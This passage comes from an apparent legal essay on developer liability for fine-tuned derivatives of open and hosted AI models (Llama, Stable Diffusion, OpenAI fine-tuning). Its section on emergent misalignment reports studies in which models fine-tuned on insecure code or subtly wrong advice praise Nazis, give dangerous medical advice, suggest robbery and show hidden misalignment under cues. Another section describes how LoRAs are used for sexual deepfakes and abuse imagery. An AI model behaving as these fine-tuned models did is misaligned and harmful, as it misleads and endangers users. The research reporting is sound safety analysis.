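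If a developer has a duty to prevent harm, a statement to a journalist does little to meet it. The statement may warn customers or persuade a website to take a derivative down, but neither would have had much effect on a military research institute. A disavowal can even hurt the developer later, because it shows that the developer knew about the misuse by that date.

Meta kept full control only over how it released its next models. It published weights again with Llama 4. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the military ban and also forbids users to intentionally remove safety measures, which the Llama 2 policy did not mention. Adding bans does not stop people who ignore the policy. Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers, but that would also have shut out many people who modify the models harmlessly.

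Some American politicians preferred government rules to rules set by developers. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, cited the Llama story as a reason for export controls on AI. Such controls could punish an American developer for a future release, but they could not undo the release of Llama 2. There was less progress internationally. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (July 2025) criticized global forums on AI for paying too little attention to military uses of open models.

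### Control, care or neither?

An unenforced licence term is poor evidence of control. Meta's right to end a licence is a power it could use, and the judgments on armed groups turned on what backers actually did. The same licence makes modifiers the owners of their derivatives, which points away from control and also from adoption. (It also makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether their use is appropriate, and requires them to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over it. Those clauses settle matters between Meta and its users. An injured stranger has not agreed to them.)

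The licence term is some evidence of care, because it can deter some people. A firm like Brook has customers and assets to lose, and would probably hesitate to break a written ban on untested medical use. Cheung's description of such restrictions as "paper tigers" is fair for the PLA but too sweeping for everyone else. The term's value as a precaution therefore depends on who is likely to cause the harm. If the main danger comes from people beyond the reach of any court that would enforce the licence, a developer that relies on the licence alone has taken almost no precaution.

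Meta's policy for Llama 3 contained the same military ban, but DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that Scale AI had fine-tuned Defense Llama from Llama 3 over the previous year and that officials were already using it on classified networks. Meta presumably waived the ban for its partner. The ban therefore let Meta choose which law-abiding companies could build military tools, but gave it no control over the researchers it most wanted to exclude.

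To decide whether a developer took real care or only appeared to, a court could follow the Tehran judges, who looked at how the same authorities behaved on other occasions. The Llama 2 licence also has commercial terms, such as a rule that companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence. If a developer enforced terms like that but ignored reports of dangerous derivatives, it could not easily claim that it lacked the means to act on them. The Llama 2 policy gives an email address for reporting violations, and Meta's response to those reports would be better evidence of care than the wording of the ban.

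### From a list of models to a merged product

A developer can associate itself with a derivative much more closely than Meta did with Defense Llama. The table shows how Article 11 applies to Aster and Brook.

| What Aster does | Does it adopt Brook's conduct? |
|---|---|
| Includes the assistant in a list of community models | No |
| Publishes a promotional case study | No. This is approval. |
| Puts its brand on the assistant beside Brook's | Only if it presents the assistant as its own work |
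| Invests in Brook | No |
| Buys Brook | Not by the purchase alone, but probably yes if it keeps selling the assistant unchanged |
| Builds the assistant into its own product | Yes, for whatever it takes over unchanged |

A list of community models usually shows only that the models exist. The Yugoslavia tribunal considered a similar situation in the Nikolić case, which is quoted in the judgment on the Azerbaijani officer, as reproduced on lagen.nu. Unknown people had seized a suspect in Yugoslavia and taken him to Bosnia, where he came into the custody of SFOR, the international peacekeeping force. SFOR was obliged to pass him on to the prosecutors, and the tribunal found no collusion or official involvement in the kidnapping. SFOR had received him in the ordinary course of its work, which is very different from adopting the kidnapping as its own act.

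Shared branding can be mistaken for endorsement. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* requires the names of certain derivatives to begin with "Llama". Clinics can learn from a required name which base model the modifier used, but not whether the developer has looked at the result. A joint launch of "Aster Dose, by Aster and Brook" would suggest endorsement, particularly if Aster's own staff described it as their product.

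Meyer notes that Meta was an investor in Scale AI. This strengthens the impression of approval but does not help meet the requirements of Article 11, because an investor expresses confidence in a business but does not normally treat the business's decisions as its own.

Buying Brook would put Aster in a position similar to Greece's after it acquired Crete. If Aster withdraws the assistant on the day of the purchase, it has not adopted Brook's conduct, although the terms of the sale may still leave it with Brook's debts. If it reads the complaints about kidney patients and keeps selling the assistant, it has continued the wrong, and there is a good argument for holding it responsible from the beginning.

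Once Aster builds the assistant into its own product, it is responsible for later sales as the seller, whether or not Article 11 applies. Adoption matters for whether Aster is also responsible for Brook's earlier decisions. If Aster sells the dosing model without new tests, it treats Brook's testing as good enough to be its own. If it retrains the model and runs the kidney tests before launch, it takes over the product but does not adopt Brook's failure to run those tests.

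### Aster's page about the assistant

In the advertising variant, Aster's web page does not meet Article 11, even though Aster leaves it up after the first reports of wrong doses. Azerbaijan was not found to have adopted the killing, although it published praise for the killing itself and paid the killer. Aster has praised a useful product without mentioning the missing tests, the conduct that hurt the patient, and it may not have known about them.

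A claimant could answer that leaving the page up is like Iran's decision to keep the hostages. But Iran's decision prolonged the wrong itself. Aster's page only advertises the assistant, which Brook sells from its own copy of the weights and would go on selling if Aster took the page down. The comparison would be much closer if Aster hosted the assistant and announced, after reading the reports, that it would keep the assistant online because it was winning customers.

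Aster's responsibility could depend on how the page is worded. "See what Brook has built with our model" describes the assistant as Brook's work. But if Aster writes "Our new dosing assistant, developed with Brook," it presents the assistant as its own, and a court could reasonably treat it that way, even for the patient who was injured before the page appeared.

Article 11 leaves a gap here that lets Aster profit from a modifier's work without being responsible for it, but the gap is smaller than it looks. If the page tells clinics that the assistant is safe and Aster never checked, Aster has made its own careless statement. A clinic that bought the assistant because of the page could complain about that statement without arguing that Brook's acts were Aster's. The patient in the original case couldn't make that complaint, because the clinic was already using the assistant when Aster put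 the page up.

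## Stable Diffusion: foreseeable abuse after weights are released

Stable Diffusion is a family of AI models that turn written descriptions into pictures. Its developers published the first weights in August 2022, and other people soon trained versions that make fake, often sexual, images of real women. Offenders have also used open image models to produce child abuse imagery. Nothing suggests that the developers directed these people or adopted their work, so the judgments on armed groups are no basis for treating the abuse as the developers' own. But some misuse was predictable and the developers could not take the weights back, so they may have had a duty of their own when they decided what to publish.

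### Who trained it and who published it

The High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a lawsuit that the photo agency Getty Images brought in London, gives a detailed account of the release. The first version of Stable Diffusion grew out of research by CompVis, a university group based in Munich, and Patrick Esser of the company Runway. Stability AI, a British start-up, rented servers from Amazon and let CompVis use them. The training pictures came from LAION-5B, a German non-profit's list of 5.85 billion web links with captions.

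CompVis published versions 1.1 to 1.4 on its own pages. Stability announced the release, linked to those pages and ran version 1.4 on a paid service called DreamStudio. According to Stability, people had downloaded the model more than 200,000 times by mid-October 2022.

| Version | Released | Who published the weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | August 2022 | CompVis | CreativeML Open RAIL-M |
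| 1.5 | October 2022 | Runway | CreativeML Open RAIL-M |
| 2.0 | November 2022 | Stability | CreativeML Open RAIL++-M |
| 1.6 | November 2023 | Nobody. Stability ran it on its own servers. | None for the weights |

The first licence allowed commercial use but banned certain harmful uses. CompVis also advised against building products on the weights without extra safety measures. Version 1.5, which the judgment calls "unofficial", came from yet another organisation. Anyone who wants to hold "the developer" of Stable Diffusion responsible must therefore first work out which version the modifier used.

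### What the base model supplied and what modifiers added

Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture matches the user's description. A modifier can make the model draw a particular person by training a LoRA, a small correction to the frozen weights, on photographs of that person. A user loads the resulting file with the base model, which can then draw that person in almost any scene. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that training a LoRA takes so few photographs and so little computing power that people can do it at home.

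Because the correction is a separate file, investigators can easily make the comparison that Hacker and Holweg recommend and see what each party contributed. The base model supplies a general ability to draw realistic faces, bodies and rooms. If the victim is a private person, the likeness comes almost entirely from the modifier. A film star's likeness may come partly from the base model, whose training data probably included many pictures of the star.

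It is harder to say whether the sexual content came from the developers or from the people who modified the model. CompVis warned users that LAION-5B contained adult material, so the first versions had probably learned something about nudity before anyone modified them. But modifiers can also add sexual content themselves. Hawkins and colleagues quote one uploader who described training a model of an adult performer on sexual images.

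A base model can produce child abuse imagery without having been trained on any. *Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds such imagery and gets it removed, explains that a model which recognises both children and sexual activity can combine the two unless effective safeguards prevent it. The foundation has also seen LoRAs that offenders trained on photographs of known victims. Those likenesses came entirely from the modifiers, but the developers had trained the model on adult material as well as ordinary pictures of children, which they could have avoided by filtering out the adult material.

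### Nearly 35,000 deepfake models

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute measured the scale of the problem in two ways. They first collected every model on Civitai, a website for sharing image models, that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Four in five were LoRAs. Of the hundred most downloaded, 97 depicted women. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

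Not all of these models of identifiable people are sexual. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent as "sexy" and well under 1 per cent as "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). The tags probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid those tags. The true share is unknown because the researchers chose not to generate any images. The count also excludes models that people share privately.

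The total is not broken down by base model either. To compare base models, the researchers hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, an open image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They classed 810 of the 10,991 Stable Diffusion versions (7.3 per cent) and 1,271 of the 4,358 Flux versions (29 per cent) as deepfake models. About 96 per cent of the deepfake models in this sample depicted women.

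The sample left out rarely downloaded models and all Civitai models except LoRAs, so the percentages may not hold for all derivatives. They still suggest that most people who adapted Stable Diffusion wanted it for something other than abuse. Under the American copyright test in the Cox case, the base model would therefore look more like Sony's video recorder than a product tailored to abuse.

### Child abuse imagery

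In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. The other 4,586 were still images, about 1 per cent of all the abuse images it recorded that year, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

The number has since risen sharply. bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) gives 6,310 images for the first six months of the year. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, compares this with 4,512 for all of 2025, which is slightly below the foundation's earlier total. Using either 2025 total, the monthly rate had nearly tripled. By early October 2026, a British service that helps children get explicit images of themselves taken down had received more reports of faked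 pictures than in all of 2025.

These totals count only the material analysts found, so they don't measure how much exists. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that its video total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, and that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. None of the totals is broken down by base model, so they cannot show how much of the imagery came from Stable Diffusion.

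There is better evidence that offenders value open weights, partly because the developer cannot control how the models are used. On the forums that the Internet Watch Foundation monitors, offenders prefer models they can run on their own machines. They advise one another against cloud services, where a company might trace them, and some forums ban users who try such services. In December 2025, analysts found 202 specialised models on a single forum.

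### Filters, website rules and new crimes

Stability trained version 2.0 from scratch on data filtered to remove adult images. Version 2.0 came out only three months after the first release, so filtering was probably feasible earlier, although a later improvement does not prove that the original developers were careless. The documentation for Stability's next series, Stable Diffusion XL, no longer described the training data or mentioned adult content.

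People kept using the earlier versions after the filtered one came out. More than two years after its release, version 1.5 was still getting over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, according to Hawkins and colleagues. People who prefer an older model can keep using it even after the developer releases a safer one.

The sites had more control than the developers over what they hosted. Hugging Face banned content that depicted people without their consent, yet the researchers found 197 deepfake models there. At the end of 2024 Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by advertising such a model with a harmless picture.

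Civitai was stricter about models depicting children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse imagery, and the researchers found no models there for photorealistic images of minors. This suggests that the site could have done more about deepfakes of adults. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, so closing even a few accounts would have made a difference.

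The British government proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI image generator for child sexual abuse. In March 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation expected the bill to become law within weeks, and by October bdnews24.com reported that adapting or distributing models designed for this purpose was illegal.

The offence is aimed at people who make or pass on a specialised model, not at the developer of a general base model that somebody else specialises. The government also acted to let approved bodies, such as the foundation, test AI models for this kind of misuse. Generating abuse imagery is a crime in Britain, so a developer could hardly run such tests itself, and the change removes that obstacle to careful development.

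The United States and the European Union had done less. In March 2026 no American federal law explicitly covered such image generators, although prosecutors could charge people who produced the images. The EU was negotiating a law that would criminalise creating, fine-tuning or distributing the models. After the figures for early 2026 came out, the Internet Watch Foundation was still urging the EU to act (*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*).

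### What the court decided about Stability

Getty's lawsuit concerned its photographs and watermarks, so the judge did not have to decide whether Stability was responsible for other people's derivatives. But the High Court considered whether Stability was responsible for version 1 when people downloaded it from CompVis's pages. Getty pointed out that Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, had sought money for "our cutting edge open image model" before the release. The judge thought that people working on a joint project would naturally talk this way. CompVis controlled the pages, and the licence listed Esser, CompVis's Robin Rombach and "contributors" as the copyright owners. The judge concluded that Stability had not published these versions and had only provided links showing where to find them.

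The judge also held that lending the computers did not make Stability directly liable. Even directing or commissioning the researchers' work would not have been enough for the kind of claim Getty was making. This basis for liability is narrower than Article 8, under which a state is responsible for wrongful conduct it instructed. But Getty had expressly given up any argument that Stability was jointly liable with the researchers, so the ruling does not protect everyone who pays for a model and lets somebody else publish it.

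PPC Land's *High Court rules Stable Diffusion training does not infringe copyright* reports that the court held Stability responsible for trademark violations when its own services, DreamStudio and its developer platform, produced pictures with Getty-style watermarks. The article says the result was different for the CompVis release because it came before Stability's commercial involvement. That is hard to reconcile with the judgment, since Stability was promoting DreamStudio on the day the weights came out, and the result depended on who had published them.

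Getty Images welcomed the finding that the model's provider, not its user, is responsible for the watermarks. Getty says this is because the provider controls the training images. That reasoning would divide responsibility for a derivative between the original developer, who chose the images for the base model, and the modifier, who chose those for the LoRA. Getty lost its claim that the model itself was an infringing copy of its photographs. According to the law firm CMS, the court gave permission to appeal on that point in December 2025.

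### Testing and filtering before release

Some later developers took more precautions before release. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss language models in August 2025, it tested what a hostile modifier might do by fine-tuning the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that even these versions did not reach the level it classes as "high" capability under its own safety rules.

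This is a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses harmful requests, because it measures what a modifier could turn the model into. But OpenAI chose the threshold and judged the result itself, and modifiers may find better methods after the weights are released.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, The Next Web reported in October 2026. It published the model's weights the following month. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so this undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at ordinary work.

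Removing material from the training data can be a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse, because someone who fine-tunes the model has to supply what is missing. This helps more when the missing material is a large body of specialist knowledge, which few people could replace, than when it is photographs of a film star, which are easy to find.

### Should foreseeable misuse create a duty?

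Two weeks before the public release of Stable Diffusion, an engineer at Hugging Face raised the risk of misuse in a group chat with Stability's staff. As the High Court recorded, the engineer imagined that someone "takes the open model without safety safeguards, generates horrible things" and says that Stable Diffusion made them. The engineer was mainly concerned about damage to the brand and suggested giving the open model a different name from Stability's service. The message shows that people involved in the release expected some misuse, but not that they expected child abuse imagery or tens of thousands of celebrity models.

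Expecting that some people will misuse a model does not amount to knowingly assisting them, just as the gun makers' knowledge did not in Mexico's lawsuit. That expectation also should not be enough to treat every harmful derivative as the developer's act, since somebody will misuse almost any popular model.

The case for a duty of care over the release itself is stronger. The deepfake would remain the modifier's act, and the developer would be responsible only if it had published the weights without reasonable precautions. Like Serbia's duty to prevent genocide, this duty would not depend on control, but it would begin earlier and would not require influence over a particular modifier. The judgments on armed groups do not create such a duty, so a court or legislature would have to create it.

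Because releasing weights is irreversible, it is reasonable to expect more care beforehand. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter when the first complaints arrive, but one that publishes the weights has to do that work before release, because people can go on using the unfiltered version for years.

The standard should also rise as evidence of misuse builds up. In August 2022 the developers of Stable Diffusion had little experience with open image models. When Flux came out two years later, Civitai had been hosting models of celebrities since November 2022. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of these models jumped in the month Flux was released. A company that publishes a capable image model today cannot plausibly say that it did not foresee sexual deepfakes, though whether it was careless would still depend on what it did about them.

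Victims might seldom recover any money, as in Bosnia's case against Serbia, because the developer could reply that the modifier would have used another model or trained the missing ability back in. Hawkins and colleagues accept that easy fine-tuning limits what developers' filters can achieve. A regulator could avoid this difficulty in enforcing the duty if the law let it penalise a careless release before anyone had proved an individual injury.

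The duty could also do harm if developers responded by publishing nothing. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open weights would drive people towards unsupervised channels and hurt countries that cannot afford to train their own models. The evidence for the first claim is indirect, and includes AI chip smuggling and employees' use of AI tools that their companies have banned. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not that just as much abuse would occur. Offenders avoid cloud services, which suggests that supervision deters at least some of them.

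The point about poorer countries is stronger, and many hobbyists and small firms would lose out too. These losses are a reason to require testing and filtering where they would help, and to expect a developer to withhold the weights only when the likely harm is very serious and nothing else would reduce it.

The right precaution also depends on who the modifier is. A warning is useless against someone who wants to make sexual images of a classmate, but it could work well with a firm like Brook. Suppose Aster's tests show that ordinary medical fine-tuning often makes the model stop referring users to a pharmacist. If Aster publishes the weights without fixing or disclosing this, it has been careless towards patients, even though it has never heard of Brook. A warning issued a year later might never reach a firm that already has its copy. But if Aster tested the model properly and published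 what it found, Brook alone would be at fault for skipping the kidney tests.

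## Fine-tuning on the developer's own servers: control that continues

In hosted fine-tuning, the original developer can refuse the customer's training data, block the finished model or switch it off later. If the developer has a duty to prevent harm, these powers make its failure to act much harder to excuse. They are only weak grounds for treating the customer's acts as the developer's own, because being able to stop a product is different from directing the people who make it.

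### From training file to running product

Under OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, customers start by uploading a file of at least ten examples, each pairing a prompt with the desired answer. OpenAI then holds all the examples the customer wants the model to imitate. It may not know what the product is for, although the examples for a dosing tool would make that fairly obvious.

OpenAI can reject a customer's file before training. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on the company's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had labeled a training file unsafe without explaining why. The customer had run the entries through a moderation model, which flagged none of them. Microsoft, which offers a similar service, tells customers which kinds of harmful content made a file fail, such as violence or self-harm. Checks like these could catch a file full of threats, but would probably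 miss a wrong dose for a patient with weak kidneys, because it looks like any other medical answer.

If the file passes, OpenAI trains the model and gives the customer an identifier for using it over the internet. Before the customer can deploy the model, OpenAI tests it for 13 categories of harmful output, including threats, instructions for self-harm and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. It blocks a model that fails too many tests in any category and tells the customer which categories it failed. None of the categories covers medical accuracy, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations too. The checks are not always consistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum thread, a customer reported failing them with a dataset that had passed before, and someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence.

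Once the model is in use, every question and answer passes through OpenAI's servers, and one of its interfaces stores answers for 30 days by default. The May 2025 version of its services agreement allows OpenAI to use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. A host with such a contract could not claim that it was forbidden to look at that content. It could object that reading patients' questions would invade their privacy, which is a good reason to check samples or follow up complaints instead of reading everything.

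The agreement also requires customers to sign a healthcare addendum before they process legally protected patient information. A host that has signed one with a customer knows that the customer works in healthcare, even if nobody at the host has read any of the model's answers.

An earlier version of OpenAI's business agreement allowed it to suspend a customer if the law required it, if the customer broke the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or to deal with a "Security Emergency", which included any use that posed a credible risk of harm. OpenAI could act without notice when necessary. The agreement that replaced this version, dated 1 January 2026, has much the same three grounds for suspension, according to *OpenAI business terms*, a ConductAtlas tracking page with machine-written summaries.

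The 2025 agreement makes customers solely responsible for how they use the outputs and describes the two companies as independent contractors, not agents. These terms are some evidence that the companies are not running a joint operation, but a court should still look at how they work together, as the judges in the Tadić appeal did.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, state that the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The same clause makes customers responsible for following the law when they use the services in healthcare, so it does not quite ban that use. If Aster had such a clause and still hosted an obvious dosing tool, the clause would be evidence that Aster understood the danger. The terms mention fine-tuning files only in an exception to OpenAI's promise to cover intellectual property claims against its customers.

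### OpenAI is closing the service

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which it plans to do on 14 January for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that.

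Other companies have continued to offer hosted fine-tuning. Tessl, a software company, reported on its blog that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Google, and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon.

The closure shows that a host like OpenAI can retire all the derivatives of a model on one date, which the developers of Stable Diffusion could not do. But OpenAI directs its customers very little in doing so. They have to find a replacement by January, and they decide for themselves what to build with it.

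### Six thousand examples of insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can make it behave badly on others, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers contained praise for Nazis, lies about facts or dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

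In one control dataset, the users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The original study found no emergent misalignment in models trained on this dataset, which suggested that the context of the flawed code mattered as well as the code itself. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples did give misaligned answers when the test questions included cues from the training prompts.

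The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to get money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly greater effect than obviously wrong ones. This matters to a firm like Brook, whose staff could easily overlook subtle errors in thousands of medical examples.

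Other companies' models show the effect too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured how often emergent misalignment happens in four open models. They fine-tuned versions of each model on 5,400 examples of medical, legal or security advice, which was subtly harmful for some versions and good for others. They then asked each version the same eight open-ended questions, about 30 times each, and had another AI model grade the answers. The versions trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 16.7 to 35 per cent of the time, with the highest rate coming from a model trained on medical advice. The versions trained on good advice gave them at most 0.42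 per cent of the time, or about once in 240 answers.

The leading explanation is that models learn about many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from their original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious patterns. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler parts called features, and found a feature they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the versions fine-tuned on bad answers. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a similar feature in an open model without harmful fine-tuning, up to 62 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

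This explanation is incomplete. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause the effect, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on them did. So the style or format of the examples, as well as their subject, seems to matter.

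### Who caused an effect that nobody expected?

The modifier's data is clearly a cause of emergent misalignment, since the same models hardly ever gave misaligned answers after training on good advice. The base model is also a cause, because it already contained the patterns that the bad data strengthened. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores afterwards. Neither cause would have been enough alone, so there is no obvious way to say what share of the harm came from the developer and what share from the modifier.

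Suppose Brook fine-tunes its assistant on AI-written examples that contain subtly wrong doses. The assistant then recommends wrong doses and also encourages a bored receptionist to try the clinic's sedatives. Brook should have checked the doses. But before researchers discovered emergent misalignment, neither company had good reason to expect the assistant to give the receptionist that advice. OpenAI's researchers still called the effect surprising in 2025. If the law made companies liable only for carelessness, the receptionist might have had no claim against either company, even though both had helped cause the harm.

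Now that the effect has been published, each company can be expected to foresee more. Brook has another reason to check its examples and to test the assistant on questions unrelated to doses. But a small medical firm is less likely than the model's developer to follow AI research, so Aster should warn its customers. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide recommends evaluations but doesn't mention that errors on one subject can affect answers on others. If Aster gave no warning, it could be responsible for that omission, though the choice of data would still be Brook's.

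It is harder to say what Aster should have done differently when it trained the base model. Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning produced the effect about equally in versions of GPT-4o with and without safety training. When they used reinforcement learning on another model, o3-mini, the safety-trained version was affected less. So more safety training might help in some cases, but Aster did not carelessly leave out a known fix.

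The case for testing derivatives after fine-tuning is stronger. Wang and colleagues used the toxic persona feature to tell misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before their ordinary tests showed a problem, and they proposed such checks as an early warning system. In hosted fine-tuning, only Aster could run such a check, because Brook never receives the weights and cannot examine the model's internal activity.

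### Choices that a modifier cannot fully undo

The base model can also limit a derivative in less dramatic ways. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Supply Chains* by training more than 10,000 small image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. Most water birds appear against water, so a classifier can learn to judge by the background. They penalised some base models for treating pictures differently according to their backgrounds, as a stand-in for fairness between groups of people. They then fine-tuned those models with penalties of various kinds and strengths.

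Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness, but the more strongly the researchers had constrained the base model, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness was in its derivatives. The base model's constraint affected the achievable results more than the constraint applied during fine-tuning.

Hopkins and colleagues represent the base model as f(x) = Σφᵢ(x)wᵢ, where each φᵢ is a feature computed from the input x, and wᵢ is how much that feature counts. Fine-tuning replaces each wᵢ with a new value rᵢ but keeps the same features. If the developer's choices produced features that leave out something useful, the modifier cannot recover it by reweighting the features. This is a simplification, because real fine-tuning often changes the features too.

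Aster may therefore be right that Brook overrode one of its design choices, even though the choice still affects how well the assistant works. Investigators would miss this remaining influence if they tested only that one behaviour on both versions. They can detect it only by measuring several properties together. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup because the contributions of its components are hard to separate.

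The experiment used small bird classifiers, so it does not show how large this influence would be in a medical chatbot. Lasting influence is also not the same as control. The features a developer chose years earlier may still influence a model, but that is not evidence of who decided to sell an untested product.

### Does the power to stop amount to direction?

In the version where Aster hosts the model, a claimant could point out that Aster accepted Brook's file, approved the finished model and produces every answer. If Brook needs Aster's permission to continue, Aster's failure to object looks a lot like consent.

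But a veto still lets Brook choose among everything that Aster allows. Aster's tests do shape the assistant somewhat, because Brook would have to retrain a model that failed the test for violent content. If that retraining caused the harm, Aster would be closer to having directed it. Here the harm came from Brook's failure to test the assistant on kidney patients, which Aster's checks did not cover. Aster therefore did not have effective control of the operation that went wrong.

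Automatic approval is also different from a manager's decision to approve a launch despite knowing that tests are missing. The difference would be smaller if Aster's launch form included a question about tests on vulnerable patients, Brook answered "none", and the software approved the assistant anyway. Nobody at Aster would have read the answer, but someone there would have decided that the software should approve such products. If, as Boutin holds, responsibility can rest on the decision to deploy an automated system, that person's decision would be the conduct to examine.

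Aster's hosting gives Brook the support that overall control requires, but Aster does not plan Brook's work by giving every customer the same terms and safety checks. Even if Aster retired the base model and forced Brook to rebuild its product by a certain date, that would affect only Brook's timetable. Aster could have overall control if its account managers helped set Brook's goals and supervised its progress.

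The patient might do better to argue that Aster itself broke the law by running the assistant, as Stability reportedly did when its own services produced pictures with Getty-style watermarks. A law that made the operator of a medical AI system responsible for its safety could apply to Aster in the same way, and the patient would not have to prove that Aster controlled Brook.

| What happens in the hosting variant | Effective control | Overall control | Breach of a duty to prevent, if Aster has one |
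|---|---|---|---|
| Aster relies on automatic checks, and nobody has complained | No | No | Arguable, if Aster knows that it hosts a dosing tool |
| Complaints about wrong doses sit unread | No | No | Probably |
| Aster reads the complaints and leaves the assistant running | No | No | Yes |
| Aster's staff decide which tests Brook runs and when it launches | Yes | Probably, for this product | Yes, if they should have noticed the missing tests |

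Aster's power to stop the assistant matters most in the last column, because the ICJ tied the extent of the duty to a party's capacity to influence events. The first row depends on what Aster should have known. It seems reasonable to expect a host that has signed a healthcare addendum to ask whether the customer has tested a dosing tool on vulnerable patients.

### Does screening count for or against the host?

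Routine screening should not count as direction, because a host that applies the same tests to thousands of customers has not formed a plan for any of them. Screening is evidence that the host took care to prevent the kinds of harm it tests for, but it can count against the host if someone sees a worrying result and approves the model anyway.

Passing a standard test is weaker evidence that a model is aligned than it once seemed. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 good examples could fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that even after fine-tuning on 10,000 good examples, their models could give misaligned answers when the questions resembled the original training data.

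The same problem appeared when the researchers mixed good and bad examples. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3 per cent of the time when the prompts included cues from the training data. They fine-tuned the models through OpenAI's own service, so OpenAI's checks evidently did not block them, though the researchers may have had a special arrangement.

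Since these results were published in April 2026, a host can't reasonably treat a pass on general questions as enough for a product in a dangerous field. The host has the customer's training file, so it can write test questions that resemble it. A developer that publishes weights usually can't do this because it never sees the modifiers' data. Testing every derivative this closely might be too expensive, but a host could reserve such tests for medical products and others that could seriously hurt people.

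Aster's standard checks would therefore count for little in the kidney patient's case, because none of them covered doses. The training file would be more important evidence, because Brook's examples taught the assistant to stop referring users to a pharmacist, and Aster had them on its servers before the assistant went on sale.

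## The EU AI Act and California's vetoed bill: responsibility by share of computing

The tests so far depend on what the original developer did, knew or could have stopped, all of which is hard to prove. The European Commission and California's legislature both chose a measure that is easier to check, the amount of computing used to modify a model. A modifier who uses enough computing takes on the duties of a model's developer. Brook and almost every other modifier use far too little, so these rules matter most for the responsibilities they leave with the original developer.

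### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. The Act does not specify when this happens, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and they do not cover liability for injuries.

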